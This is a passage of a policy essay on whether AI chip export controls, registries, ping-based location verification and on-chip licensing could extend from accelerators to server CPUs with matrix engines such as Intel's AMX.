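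Inspecting CPUs would also be more intrusive. An accelerator in a training cluster holds mostly model weights and the data passing through them, whereas a hospital's server holds patient records and a bank's holds account balances. If firmware hashed a random copy of that memory, the hash alone would reveal nothing, but the owner would later have to show what data produced it. Shavit proposes doing this on an isolated computer that both sides trust. Even so, a hospital would be submitting patient data to prove that it had not trained an AI model.

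Inspectors also cannot easily identify suspicious CPU clusters from outside. Sastry and colleagues acknowledge that most large data centres contain general-purpose hardware, so satellite images of a building may not show whether it is used for AI.

### The performance argument

The early literature treated CPUs as too slow to be worth controlling. *Why AI Chips Matter* (Khan, 2020) estimated that AI chips were 10 to 1,000 times as cost-effective for training as ordinary chips such as CPUs. Its combined figure of 100 to 10,000 times compares new AI chips with ordinary chips made on old technology, so the smaller range is the right one for a modern CPU.

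In CSET's *AI Chips* (2020), Khan and Alexander Mann equated a thousandfold efficiency advantage for AI chips over CPUs with 26 years of progress in CPUs. They acknowledged that CPUs could do some simpler AI tasks but said they were "becoming less and less useful as AI advances". At that rate of progress, CPU efficiency doubles every 2.6 years, so a tenfold advantage would be worth under nine years. The argument for ignoring CPUs therefore depends a lot on whether the advantage is closer to tenfold or a thousandfold.

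These figures predate Intel's first server CPUs with AMX. At its base clock, the 128-core Xeon has about a quarter of the H100's theoretical peak speed for 16-bit arithmetic. However, peak speed is a poor guide to cost, and the H100 is no longer the fastest accelerator.

Whether it makes sense to leave CPUs out also depends on what the controls are for. Sastry and colleagues are mainly concerned with the most capable models, which take enormous training runs, and they concede that hardware controls do less to govern small deployments. CPUs are poorly suited to training runs of that size, but they can run finished models, and CSET found in 2024 that companies using CPUs for AI mostly used them this way. If the aim is only to limit frontier training, leaving CPUs out weakens the controls little. But BIS is also concerned about running models, which makes the exclusion harder to defend.

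### How many chips there are

The Deloitte forecast gives a worldwide upper limit for accelerators. The research firm Dell'Oro, quoted in New Market Pitch's *What is the real market size of the AI chip market?*, estimated that the big US cloud companies deployed 5 million accelerators suitable for training in 2024. The table lists both figures alongside approximate ones for other processors.

| Type of chip | Units a year | Year | Basis |
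|---|---|---|---|
| All chips | 1.05 trillion | 2025 | Deloitte |
| Arm-based chips | about 30 billion | mid-2020s | round figure |
| Phone processors | about 1.2 billion | mid-2020s | round figure |
| PC processors | 250–300 million | mid-2020s | round figure |
| Server CPUs | 20–30 million | mid-2020s | rough estimate |
| Generative-AI chips, worldwide | under 20 million | 2026 | Deloitte forecast |
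| Accelerators, large US cloud companies | 5 million | 2024 | Dell'Oro, via New Market Pitch |

The round figures are order-of-magnitude estimates, not survey results. The rows overlap because nearly every phone processor is Arm-based. The server row is the least certain. It assumes 12 to 15 million servers a year, most with about two CPUs.

The tiny share of all chips that advocates quote for AI chips is accurate but not very informative, mainly because most chips cost well under a dollar and nobody would think of tracking them. O'Gara and colleagues give a figure of less than 0.00025% for 2023, but it comes from the same researchers whose method Sastry and colleagues' estimate relies on, so the two don't confirm each other. The share has since grown to about 0.002%, according to Deloitte's numbers (its text has 0.2%, evidently a slip), which is roughly seven times the 2022 share if the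 definitions are comparable. Accelerators are no longer rare compared with server CPUs, and the two may now sell in similar numbers.

Accelerators and CPUs also differ in how they are sold and moved. Accelerators pass through distributors and resellers too, but mostly as boards or complete servers that need a data centre's power and cooling. A server CPU fits in the palm of a hand, and a technician can lift it out of its socket in minutes and fit it in another compatible machine. Intel and AMD sell CPUs to server makers and to distributors, who supply smaller assemblers, resellers and shops.

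CPUs are also resold and may then be used for years. When a cloud company retires its servers, dealers take them apart and sell the CPUs individually, often abroad. Epoch AI puts the typical life of an Nvidia data-centre chip at three to six years, but hospital servers and home PCs can easily last longer. Each resale can leave a registry entry out of date, and the later sellers tend to be small businesses with no compliance department.

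### A fairer comparison

CPU tracking could be limited to the chips that matter for AI, which are recent server models with matrix engines. So far, these are mostly Intel Xeons sold since 2023. AMD's server CPUs have mostly relied on vector instructions, which process a row of numbers at a time, while matrix engines process a block.

Intel doesn't publish unit sales by model, so any count of its server CPUs with AMX rests on assumptions. If Intel supplies 60% to 70% of the 20 to 30 million server CPUs sold each year, and half to four-fifths of Intel's have AMX, then it sells 6 to 17 million of these a year. Three or four years of sales at that rate would put very roughly 20 to 60 million in service. The true number could be outside this range, since Intel's share has been falling and some of its newer Xeons don't have AMX, but it is much more likely to be in the tens of millions than the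 billions.

A performance limit would shrink the set further. When CSET checked more than 900 AI chip products against the 2023 export rules, it found 13 Xeon models that appeared to fall in the lighter tier of control. It listed only four chips as CPUs that might need a full licence: three Tachyum Prodigy models and Tesla's D1, which Tesla designed for training AI. Models near the top of Intel's range probably make up a small part of its sales, so a registry limited to them might well be smaller than one for accelerators.

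Numbers matter less than one might expect for inspections. Shavit derives how many chips inspectors must sample to have a 90% chance of catching a forbidden training run within a month of its end. If each chip records its memory about once every ten days, and the run uses a small part of the total stock, the formula reduces to approximately:

Inspections per year ≈ 884 × C ÷ D

Here C is the number of chips in the stock and D is the size of the run in chip-days. With 10 million H100s and a run of 115,000 chip-days, inspectors need about 77,000 samples a year. If the stock were instead 100 million CPUs, each a tenth as fast, C would be ten times larger, but the run would also take ten times as many chip-days, so inspectors would still need about 77,000 samples. For a given run, the number of samples depends on the total computing power of the stock, regardless of how many chips provide it.

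The formula assumes a complete directory of chips and working firmware on every one. The cost of providing these rises with the number of chips, and visits cost more when the chips are spread over many small sites. Growing chip sales are making the scheme harder to apply even to accelerators. Shavit calculated that about 230 inspectors could cover 10 million chips worldwide, which was more than five times the stock in 2022, but the industry may now be selling more than 10 million a year.

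### Accelerators in ordinary devices

The distinction between CPUs and accelerators is also blurring in consumer devices. Many new phones and laptops contain a neural processing unit, a small accelerator for tasks such as recognising speech, and Apple's recent processors support Arm's Scalable Matrix Extension (SME). Sastry and colleagues expected a lot of AI to run on devices like these. They did not expect the most powerful models to be trained on them, because the chips lack fast connections to one another. They also thought it unlikely that anyone could gain control of most of these devices.

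Gaming GPUs are a more serious problem. O'Gara and colleagues report that customers have bought them in bulk and connected them for AI training, in breach of Nvidia's terms of service. Their main handicap is again slow communication between chips, which Shavit puts at 64 gigabytes per second for the RTX 4090, compared with 900 for the H100. Shavit cites research suggesting that large-scale training over slow links may be possible but would take substantially more money and time. If such training became practical, Shavit would consider monitoring data centres or regulating the high-capacity network switches that connect the chips.

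Sastry and colleagues anticipated this. They advise excluding non-AI chips but also recommend revisiting the list of controlled technologies periodically. According to CSET, Alibaba Cloud was already advertising Xeon CPUs in 2024 as an alternative to AI chips for running models, and Naver in South Korea was replacing Nvidia GPUs with Xeons for certain applications.

Shavit acknowledges that leaving such hardware unmonitored sets a minimum size for the training runs that the system can reliably detect, because anyone with enough untracked chips can do a smaller run unobserved. Each generation of CPUs with faster matrix engines raises that minimum relative to the runs that worry governments, unless those runs grow at least as quickly.

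## Registering and locating chips

Researchers designed chip registries and location verification for accelerators. Most of the steps would also work on a recent server CPU, because Intel and AMD already put suitable keys in their server chips for other purposes. The harder problems come from how people own and use CPUs.

### An accelerator in the registry

The United States has no such registry yet, so the accelerator in this example is hypothetical. Its entry begins at the factory, where the designer gives the chip a serial number and a private key, then sends the registry that number and the matching public key. IAPS suggests that the entry could also include the buyer's identity and the site or country where the chip will run.

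The designer sells the chip to a server maker in Taiwan, which builds it into an eight-chip server and sells that to a cloud company in Singapore. Each sale adds a line to the register with the date, seller, buyer, address and any export licence. The think tank CNAS (2025) proposed that BIS use its existing powers to collect much of this information by requiring companies to notify it when they export, re-export or transfer ownership of a controlled chip.

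Suppose a cloud company sells a three-year-old server to a dealer in Japan. If only the seller has to report the sale, it can name a buyer that doesn't exist. A better rule would keep the seller responsible for the chips in the server until the buyer confirms the transfer, which would give the seller a reason to check that the buyer exists. Smugglers could still set up a shell company to confirm the transfer, but that would give investigators a name and an address.

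The registry is probably weakest when chips are scrapped, because an owner could report a chip as destroyed and sell it to a smuggler. The registry could ask for a recycler's certificate or the dead chip itself. The designer could also cancel the certificate for the chip's key so that its signed statements fail verification, but neither measure would disable a chip that had already been smuggled.

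IAPS compares location verification to the system for blocking stolen phones, in which a mobile network checks each phone's identity number against a blocklist and refuses service to any phone on it. The phone system works because a phone is of little use without a network. An accelerator in a private data centre doesn't need anybody's permission to connect, so a regulator has to ask for proof of its location.

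### Timing a reply

A ping-based check uses a trusted server at a known place, which researchers call a landmark. To check the accelerator while it is in Singapore, a regulator could use a landmark in the same city:

1. The landmark sends the chip a new random number and starts a timer.
2. The chip signs the number with its private key and sends back the result.
3. The landmark stops the timer and checks the signature against the public key in the registry.
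4. Software converts the delay into a limit on the chip's distance.

The conversion is:

Distance ≤ signal speed × round-trip time ÷ 2

The division by two accounts for the signal travelling out and back. Light in optical fibre travels about 200 kilometres per millisecond. If the reply arrives after 4 milliseconds, the chip is at most 200 × 4 ÷ 2 = 400 kilometres from the landmark. Leaving aside disputed islands, the nearest part of China is Hainan, a little under 2,000 kilometres from Singapore, so the chip is not in China.

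A determined smuggler might use a radio or satellite link, which carries signals at close to the speed of light in a vacuum, about 300 kilometres per millisecond. A cautious regulator would assume that speed because no signal can travel faster.

| Round-trip time | Limit at fibre speed | Limit at vacuum speed | Rules out Hainan? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 ms | 400 km | 600 km | yes |
| 12 ms | 1,200 km | 1,800 km | yes |
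| 16 ms | 1,600 km | 2,400 km | only if the link is fibre |
| 45 ms | 4,500 km | 6,750 km | no |

A fast reply is good evidence that the chip is near the landmark, because smugglers can delay a reply but can't make it arrive sooner than physics allows. A slow reply doesn't show whether the chip is near or far. If the reply takes 45 milliseconds, the chip could be in Shenzhen, or it could be across the street from the landmark on a congested connection.

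Honest chips often reply slowly because internet traffic follows commercial agreements between networks and can take long routes. IAPS describes a possible route from Moscow to New York, through Stockholm and Munich, that is 11,050 kilometres long, although the cities are about 7,500 kilometres apart. After some experiments with real ping times, IAPS thought that a test based on the speed of light in a vacuum might fail honest chips more than half the time.

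A regulator can reduce these failures by having the landmarks ping one another to measure how long ordinary traffic takes in each region. But this makes the check less secure. If ordinary traffic between Hainan and Singapore took 40 milliseconds, a regulator might accept any reply under 30. A smuggler with a private fibre line, free of congestion and detours, could answer from Hainan in just over 20 milliseconds and pass the check.

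Every millisecond the chip spends signing adds 100 kilometres, at fibre speed, to the limit on its estimated distance from the landmark. In most servers the challenge also has to pass through the CPU to reach the accelerator. A method from older research on measuring distance by timing avoids the signing delay. The chip and the landmark agree on a secret in advance, the chip answers the timed challenge with a short code based on that secret, and the slow signing happens outside the timed part.

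One nearby landmark is enough to show that a chip is outside China. To find out where the chip is, a regulator needs several landmarks. The chip's reply time to each one limits its location to a circle around that landmark, and the chip must be where the circles overlap. According to IAPS, recent methods have a median error below 10 kilometres when landmarks are plentiful and well placed, though the error can reach about 1,000 kilometres with other methods and conditions. Precision matters more near borders. Gdańsk, Poland, is about 100 kilometres from the Russian exclave of Kaliningrad, so a landmark in Gdańsk would need a reply within about one millisecond to rule out Kaliningrad.

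### What the checks would cost and catch

Timing checks of this kind come mostly from research on cloud storage, where customers wanted to know whether a provider had breached its contract by moving their data to a cheaper country. Brass and Aarne of IAPS adapted the method to AI chips in 2024, and warned that most of the earlier work assumed an opponent who only wanted to save money. Smugglers have more at stake than such an opponent, and governments have far more to spend.

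Brass and Aarne preferred timing because the alternatives are easy to fool. Researchers built a device for about $200 that faked GPS signals, and GPS reception is poor inside a data centre. Another researcher spent less than $120 to fool a system that judges location from nearby networks. Brass and Aarne concluded that chip designers could probably add timing checks through software alone, and that a system for catching smuggling would likely cost under $1 million to set up and run for several years.

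That figure looks low for a worldwide system, but the technical costs do seem modest. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* cites research suggesting that fewer than 500 landmarks could give good accuracy worldwide. It also quotes a former Intel firmware engineer who doubts that the update would be much work for Nvidia. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* reports a successful demonstration on Nvidia's H100. Following up on chips that fail the location check is a separate expense and could easily be larger.

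Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen of CSET published a fuller assessment in 2026. Feldgoise told Tavenner that they compared five kinds of method: inspectors' visits, inspections by mail, inspections by video, inventory software, and geolocation, which includes GPS and pings. They asked whether each was verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Only inspectors' visits and ping-based checks met all four criteria. The others all fell short on security, and some also on accuracy or verifiability.

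The CSET researchers then compared the two that passed in more than 10 million simulated scenarios. Inspectors never found more diverted chips per dollar than pings did. This result doesn't depend on any single assumption about prices or smuggling rates, though every scenario shares the structure of the model. It is also weak evidence about deterrence. Feldgoise expects location checks to give investigators leads and raise smugglers' costs, but says it is impossible to know how much smuggling they would deter. The researchers still think inspectors would be useful for following up suspicious results.

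The main technical objection is that location checks can be fooled. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Chip Security Act* concedes that software-only checks are easier to fool than tamper-proof hardware, which would probably need a lot more research. It argues that software checks would still deter large diversions, because a smuggler supplying a big data centre would have to fake the location of many thousands of chips. This seems right for a cluster of accelerators, but the argument is weaker for chips that go to many small buyers, as CPUs often do.

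Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* argues that a chip's location means little without context. A GPU in Singapore may be serving a US company, or it may be part of a training cluster controlled by an intermediary with ties to China, and a location ping would look the same in both cases. A registry helps if it names the real owner, but neither a registry nor a ping shows who is renting the chip over the internet, which is why BIS wrote separate rules on remote access.

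### Fleet Intelligence

Nvidia now has a working system of its own, Fleet Intelligence, which it announced in December 2025 as a tool for customers to monitor their chips across data centres. According to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026), the system combines server data with communication delays to assess whether a chip is at an authorised site.

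On 30 November 2026 Nvidia said it would require neoclouds (newer cloud companies that mainly rent out GPUs) outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence tool. The company says customers can use the tool to verify the identity and location of their products for BIS audits. It also plans to keep visiting customers' sites after delivery. Martin (2026) says in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* that the tool is free and that the wider compliance programme matters most for Nvidia's partners in places such as Malaysia and Singapore.

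Fleet Intelligence covers over 100,000 data-centre GPUs so far, fewer than the 136,000 that Megaspeed alone had imported by late 2025. The new requirement should raise the number, but it applies only to a certain type of customer, so a GPU that passes from another kind of buyer to a smuggler might never have run the tool.

The announcement weakens the argument that tracking is impracticable. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, of which Nvidia is a member, called the mandates in the Chip Security Act "potentially infeasible". Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), summarising MIT Technology Review, reports that Nvidia's representatives privately told Representative Bill Foster that the company could do it. Foster said they never put this in writing, and Nvidia didn't respond to the magazine's request to confirm it. Nvidia has acknowledged that Fleet Intelligence could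 show which country a chip is in, but would not say whether it could prevent smuggling.

Alphabet, Google's parent company, may have done something similar for longer. Two sources told Reuters that it tracks its TPUs across its data centres to guard against theft, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia GPU tracking tech proposed by US lawmakers in smuggling crackdown*. Alphabet owns the chips and the buildings, so its task is easier than that of a regulator checking other people's property.

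### The numbers and keys inside CPUs

In 1999 Intel tried to make ordinary CPUs identifiable by giving each Pentium III, a processor for home and office PCs, a 96-bit serial number that any program on the computer could read. Intel said the number would make online shopping safer and help companies keep track of their PCs. Privacy groups pointed out that websites could use it to recognise the same person across different sites, and they called for a boycott within days of the announcement in January.

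Intel responded by offering software that switched the number off by default. The German magazine *c't* then reported that a program could switch it back on without the user noticing. Privacy groups complained to the Federal Trade Commission, and in 2000 Intel confirmed that it would leave the number out of its next generation of processors. The number did not reveal a computer's location, so a government that wanted laptops to report where they were would be asking for much more than Intel did.

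Identifiers returned in server CPUs with far less protest. Since about 2013 many Xeon CPUs have had a Protected Processor Inventory Number, and AMD later added an equivalent to its EPYC server CPUs. Data-centre operators use these numbers to identify which chip produced an error. Only privileged software such as the operating system can read them, and the computer's firmware can disable them. There was no boycott, probably because the numbers identify a company's equipment and reveal almost nothing about a person.

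An inventory number is useful in a registry but is weak evidence in a location check. The chip doesn't sign the number, so someone who controls the operating system can make it report any number.

Confidential computing is a set of CPU features that keep a customer's program and data encrypted in memory, so even the cloud company running the server can't read them. Before sending any secrets, the customer needs proof that the program is running on a genuine CPU with these features active. The CPU provides this proof by signing an attestation, which the customer checks with certificates from the manufacturer.

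Intel and AMD already run online services that supply these certificates. Intel's Provisioning Certification Service issues certificates for keys derived from secrets in a particular machine's hardware. AMD's Key Distribution Service does the same for individual EPYC chips, which it looks up by chip identifier and firmware version. Each company thus has much of what a registry needs to identify a CPU, though neither service records who owns the CPU or where it is.

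A registry would also have to deal with features of both systems. In an Intel server with more than one CPU, the certificate belongs to the whole set, and an owner who replaces one CPU has to register the machine again. AMD lets a cloud company sign with a key AMD has issued to the company, rather than with the chip's own key. This protects the company's privacy by hiding which chip a customer is using, but it also prevents checks on a particular chip, so a tracking rule would have to require the chip's own key.

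### A server CPU through the same steps

A Xeon with a matrix engine could be registered much like an AI accelerator. Intel would record an identifier and a public key at the factory, and the server maker would add the server and its buyer. If a large cloud company bought the server, the entry would look almost the same as one for a GPU.

For CPUs sold individually, the registry would have to record repairs as well as resales. If a technician moves a CPU to another machine or stores it as a spare, its entry is wrong until somebody reports the change, even though nobody has broken a rule. In a server with two Intel CPUs, replacing one can also change the certificate the registry relied on.

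The timing check is simpler. A small protected program on the CPU creates a session key, and the CPU signs an attestation that includes the key's public half. The landmark checks the attestation against Intel's certificates before it starts the timer. It then sends a random number, and the program replies with a short code that only the holder of the session key could produce. If the reply takes 4 milliseconds, the CPU can be at most 400 kilometres from the landmark, the same limit as for the GPU. The CPU has a slight advantage because the message doesn't have to continue to a second chip.

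The owner would first have to turn on confidential computing, which is often switched off in a server's firmware and in some versions needs particular memory arrangements. The owner would then have to install the reporting program and let it through the firewall. Nvidia can require Fleet Intelligence as a condition of buying GPUs directly, but Intel may never deal with the company that ends up using a Xeon.

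Location checks have been tried on CPU servers before. In 2015 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published *Trusted Geolocation in the Cloud* (NIST IR 7904), which describes a working prototype on Intel servers, designed to keep a customer's workload inside chosen borders. An administrator gave each server a location tag and stored a fingerprint of the tag in the server's Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a security chip that holds keys and signs records of how a computer started up. When the server started, Intel's hardware measured the firmware and the software that runs virtual machines, and added the tag to the record. A management system checked the signed record and moved workloads only to servers with intact software and the right tag.

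The prototype shows that a CPU-based server can report a location in a form that others can verify. But the server copies that location from a tag written by the administrator rather than measuring it. If somebody moves the server from Virginia to Vietnam without changing the tag, the signed record still lists Virginia. A regulator could test the tagged location with a timing check, based on how long the server takes to reply.

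More recently, *Proof of Cloud* (Rezabek, Mahhouk and colleagues, 2025) proposed a way to link a CPU to a cloud company's premises. An attestation shows that a CPU is genuine, but not whether it is in a guarded data centre or on an attacker's workbench. The design therefore collects one signed statement from the CPU's confidential-computing system and another from the server's TPM, then checks that both come from the same physical machine. A cloud company can vouch for the TPMs in its own data centres, so the matching statements link the CPU to those data centres. The researchers built a version for Google Cloud using Intel CPUs.

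An industry alliance, also called Proof of Cloud, keeps a register that links the hardware identities of such CPUs to facilities its members have checked. This is close to a chip registry for CPUs, and companies joined voluntarily because their customers wanted the assurance. But it depends on cloud companies and checkers being honest, and a smuggler would have no reason to sign up. Physical attacks have also extracted attestation keys from server hardware, so a valid signature can't completely rule out an impostor.

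### CPUs that cannot or need not answer

Laptops are the easiest to exclude. People carry them across borders every day, and US export rules have exceptions for travellers' personal belongings and work tools. A laptop located in Shanghai may belong to a tourist, so its location is poor evidence of diversion. Checking its location repeatedly would also reveal its owner's movements. A tracking scheme would lose little by leaving out all laptops, since each one adds almost nothing to an AI cluster.

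A firmware update can add a reporting program to an older chip, but it can't add a manufacturer's secret key if the chip left the factory without one. Almost all Xeon server CPUs with matrix engines should still have usable keys, because Intel brought the relevant features to its mainstream Xeon servers in 2021, two years before it added AMX, its matrix engine. AMD's current system also dates from 2021. Keys are a bigger problem if a government also wants to cover older servers that rely on vector instructions, or chips from designers with no public certificate service.

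Offline machines are harder to track. A server in a military base, a factory or a bank's internal network may have no internet connection, often for good reason. Some AI data centres are offline too, and the CAIS Action Fund, a campaign group that supports the Chip Security Act, points to periodic on-site audits as the option for them. An auditor can count thousands of accelerators in one visit, but might need to visit dozens of firms to see the same number of offline CPUs.

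A missing reply is also weaker evidence of smuggling for a CPU than for an accelerator. A smuggler with a chip in Shenzhen would most likely disconnect it rather than try to forge a fast reply, so the check would often detect diversion through missing replies. A month without a reply from an accelerator justifies contacting the owner, since accelerators cost tens of thousands of dollars and few owners would leave one idle. A CPU that doesn't reply may be a spare, or it may be in a backup server that runs twice a year or a machine whose owner has changed the firewall.

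### False alarms in a large fleet

Even an accurate check can produce mostly false alarms if very few chips have been diverted. The share of alarms that are real is:

Real share = p × d ÷ (p × d + (1 − p) × f)

Here p is the share of chips that smugglers have diverted, d is the share of diverted chips that the check flags, and f is the share of undiverted chips that it wrongly flags. The table uses assumed values of 90% for d and 1% for f.

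| | Accelerators | Server CPUs |
|---|---|---|
| Chips in the fleet | 10 million | 50 million |
| Share diverted | 4% | 0.1% |
| Diverted chips flagged | 360,000 | 45,000 |
| Honest chips flagged | 96,000 | 499,500 |
| Share of alarms that are real | 79% | 8% |

The 4% diversion rate for accelerators equals 400,000 chips, a little below Epoch AI's central estimate of smuggling to China in 2024 and 2025. With 211,000 chips, the bottom of Epoch AI's range, about two-thirds of the alarms would still be real. The 0.1% rate for CPUs is a guess, because most CPUs can go to China without a licence today and there is little diversion to measure. The rate under a new rule would depend on how much buyers wanted the restricted models.

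The check would have to flag fewer than about one honest chip in 1,100 for half of the CPU alarms to be real. That would be difficult over the public internet. The forum post *AI Compute Governance* notes that congestion changes from moment to moment, so a formula that treats it as a fixed delay will produce errors.

Repeating the check helps filter out false alarms caused by congestion. If a chip has a 1% chance of failing the check on any day and the failures are independent, its chance of failing three days in a row is one in a million. But repetition doesn't help when the cause persists, as with a badly routed connection or a blocked port. If half of the false alarms in the table have lasting causes like these, about 250,000 CPUs will still be wrongly flagged after repeated checks, and only around 15% of the remaining alarms will be real.

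Investigators would check sites rather than single chips, which favours accelerators even more. Suppose a typical AI site has 1,000 accelerators, a typical ordinary site has 20 CPUs, and whenever one chip at a site is wrongly flagged, they all are. The 96,000 false alarms for accelerators then come from 96 sites, while the 499,500 for CPUs come from about 25,000. Limiting the scheme to large cloud companies would greatly reduce the number of CPU sites to investigate, but it would ignore the small buyers through whom a smuggler could collect CPUs.

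IAPS's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* reports that in July 2026 BIS was already struggling to carry out its existing checks, largely because of a small budget and outdated technology. With those limits, BIS might be able to follow up on 96 sites in a year, but it could not realistically investigate 25,000.

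## On-chip licensing

On-chip licensing would reduce investigators' work, because a chip that needs a new licence every few weeks will stop working in a smuggler's data centre even if nobody has noticed that it is missing. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using a Firmware-Based Design* (Petrie, 2024) describes a version for accelerators that a chip maker could deliver as a firmware update. Researchers call this offline licensing, and the chip doesn't need an internet connection. The owner of an isolated data centre could email the regulator a list of chip IDs and load the licences that the regulator sent back.

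### How an offline licence works

A licence is a small file containing the ID of one chip, a licence number and the number of clock cycles the chip may run. The regulator signs the file with its private key. The chip's firmware contains the matching public key, and its permanent memory holds the chip's ID and the number of the last licence the chip used.

1. When the chip starts up, or finishes a licence, the firmware looks for another one in memory.
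2. The firmware checks the regulator's signature, the chip ID and the size of the allowance. The licence number must also be higher than any the chip has used before.
3. If the licence passes, the firmware records its number, so that the owner can't use it again, and adds the allowed cycles to a meter.
4. The meter counts down while the chip runs. At zero the chip halts and the firmware looks for the next licence.
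5. If there isn't one, the chip sends an error message and does no more computing until the owner loads a valid licence.

Petrie's example licence allows 10^15 cycles, which a chip running at 2 billion cycles per second would use up in just under six days. A regulator could count other things, such as arithmetic operations or data moved to and from memory. Petrie prefers clock cycles because every AI chip can count them and because they approximate time, which is easy to write rules about. The meter doesn't need to distinguish AI from other work, since its only purpose is to enable or disable the chip.

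The design depends on three security features:

- Firmware verification means that the chip runs only firmware signed by its maker. Without it, an owner could load a version with no licence check.
- Rollback protection is a counter that only goes up and sets the oldest firmware version the chip will accept. Without it, an owner could reinstall genuine firmware from before licensing began.
- Secure non-volatile memory keeps its contents without power, and the owner can't rewrite it. Without it, an owner could restore the memory to its state before a licence was used, then use the licence again.

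Nvidia's product brief for the H100 mentions firmware verification and rollback protection. Rollback protection needs secure memory to hold its counter, so Petrie infers that the H100 has this memory too, but doesn't know how much of it is free.

The free space matters because one secure way to record used licences is to blow tiny fuses on the chip, which nobody can restore. Petrie guesses a chip may have tens or hundreds to spare. If a chip has 100 and each licence uses one, six-day licences would exhaust them in about 19 months. Monthly licences would last over eight years, but a regulator might then have to wait a month for a chip to stop. Restarts use up fuses too, because in the simple version the chip loses the rest of its licence when it powers down. Petrie's alternative is for the chip to generate a random request at each start and wait for the regulator to sign it. This needs no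 record of old licences, but the owner can't restart the chip without the regulator's help.

Petrie expects that physical attacks would often need expensive equipment and be hard to repeat reliably on thousands of chips. Firmware flaws are more worrying because one flaw can affect many chips. If a signed release has a flaw, any chip last updated before the fix can keep using the flawed version indefinitely. Nvidia had a similar problem in 2021, when it limited how fast some gaming cards could mine cryptocurrency and within weeks accidentally published a driver that lifted the limit on one model. Petrie thinks a licence check would probably be simpler to build than the mining limit, which had to recognise a particular kind of work, but a mistake in a signed release could undo either.

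### Later designs and what exists

Petrie's later proposal, *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025), moves the check from firmware into the circuits. The chip maker would spread thousands of small security blocks across each accelerator, and each block would stop a piece of essential logic from working unless the block had a valid licence. A block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would need at most 400 million, or 0.5% of the 80 billion in an H100. An attacker would have to defeat many blocks on every chip. But Ansari points out that the blocks are exposed across the chip, with no single tamper-proof barrier around them.

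*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) instead puts a separate guarantee processor beside the accelerator, with both inside a tamper-proof enclosure. The guarantee processor would check the accelerator's data against a set of rules and could enforce them. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) includes a much more limited option, in which the processor only signs a certificate that a rule has been kept, which the owner may show to others or keep private. If somebody tries to open the enclosure, a separate circuit wipes the secret keys and can also blow fuses that destroy the accelerator.

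One enclosure is easier to harden than thousands of scattered blocks, but an attacker who gets inside defeats the whole system. Ansari also found no published estimate of how much an accelerator would slow down if all its traffic went through a guarantee processor.

None of this was close to deployment in 2026. In April, Ansari classed off-switches and guarantee processors as technically plausible but lacking a working prototype. Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip firms would need 18 months to four years to develop on-chip mechanisms, and that it would take another four years for enough of the new chips to reach users. Two years earlier, Petrie had estimated that a firmware-only proof of concept would take about three months, but Ansari's survey mentions no working version. Existing accelerators have some of the necessary parts. The H100 can verify its firmware, sign attestations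 and count its own operations, although its counters are meant for debugging and software can access them through the firmware.

### Switching off a CPU, or part of one

If an accelerator's licence runs out, the CPU beside it keeps running, so the server can still report the problem and load a new licence. A halted CPU would stop everything on the server, including the program that fetches new licences. Many servers have a small management controller that could deliver a new licence instead, but in a hospital, doctors would already have lost access to their patients' records. RAND's version of offline licensing, which Ansari describes, cuts a GPU to 1% of its speed instead of halting it, but a hospital database slowed that much would be almost as useless as one that had stopped.

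O'Gara and colleagues note that a licence could limit one capability of a chip, such as memory transfers, and leave the rest alone. In a CPU, the obvious part to limit is the matrix engine, such as Intel's AMX. Patient databases, payroll systems and websites make little use of it, so they would run much as before. But a hospital might also use AMX to analyse scans, and that work would slow down.

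There are already several ways to enable or disable a matrix engine. The most permanent is for the chip maker to turn off a circuit with fuses at the factory. Firmware can also keep a circuit off when the computer starts. On Arm chips that have firmware at the highest privilege level, this firmware must set an enable bit for SME before Linux starts (Brown, 2021). *Booting AArch64 Linux*, part of the Linux kernel documentation, states the general rule that more privileged software must set up the control registers Linux will rely on.

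Linux also requires each program to request permission before it uses AMX, although it enables Intel's AVX-512 vector instructions automatically, according to the Linux kernel documentation's *Using XSTATE features in user space applications*. If a program tries to use AMX without permission, Linux sends it an error signal that normally ends it. Linux requires permission because AMX needs more memory than older instructions when the system saves a program's state. This permission step would make a poor licence check, since an owner can modify Linux or install another operating system.

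A licence check would therefore have to be in signed firmware or in the CPU's own circuits. Researchers have found flaws in how CPUs check signed firmware, and manufacturers have patched them.

Intel has tried to disable part of a CPU through firmware before. Its 12th-generation desktop processors, released in November 2021, contained AVX-512 circuits that Intel did not want people to use. According to PC Gamer's *Intel kills Alder Lake AVX-512 support for good*, motherboard makers gave users a way to turn them on. Intel issued new firmware to block this, and the motherboard maker MSI released a version that bypassed the block. Intel then said it would disable the circuits with fuses in future chips. The rest of the processor worked normally without AVX-512, but Intel couldn't rely on firmware to keep the feature off when some of its business partners wanted it on.

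A renewable licence can't use fuses in this way, because a blown fuse can't turn a matrix engine back on when the licence is renewed. It would need a reversible switch, preferably on the CPU itself. If the switch turned AMX off while a program was using it, the program would probably crash. Turning it off during a restart is safer, because AI software can check which instructions are available when it loads and use the vector units if there is no AMX. However, some servers run for months without restarting.

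### How much AI speed would remain

Intel's *Performance Index* (2024) gives peak speeds for its first server CPUs with AMX, in operations per core per cycle.

| Number format | With AMX | Without AMX | Share remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8-bit integers | 2,048 | 256 | 256 ÷ 2,048 = 12.5% |
| 16-bit (bfloat16) | 1,024 | 64 | 64 ÷ 1,024 = 6.25% |

Disabling AMX would thus leave an eighth of the peak speed with 8-bit numbers and a sixteenth with 16-bit numbers. *CoX-MoE* (2026) gives 16-bit speeds for one CPU of about 18 trillion operations per second with the vector units and 144 trillion with AMX. By those figures, disabling AMX would leave an eighth of the 16-bit speed, which implies vector units twice as fast as in Intel's figures.

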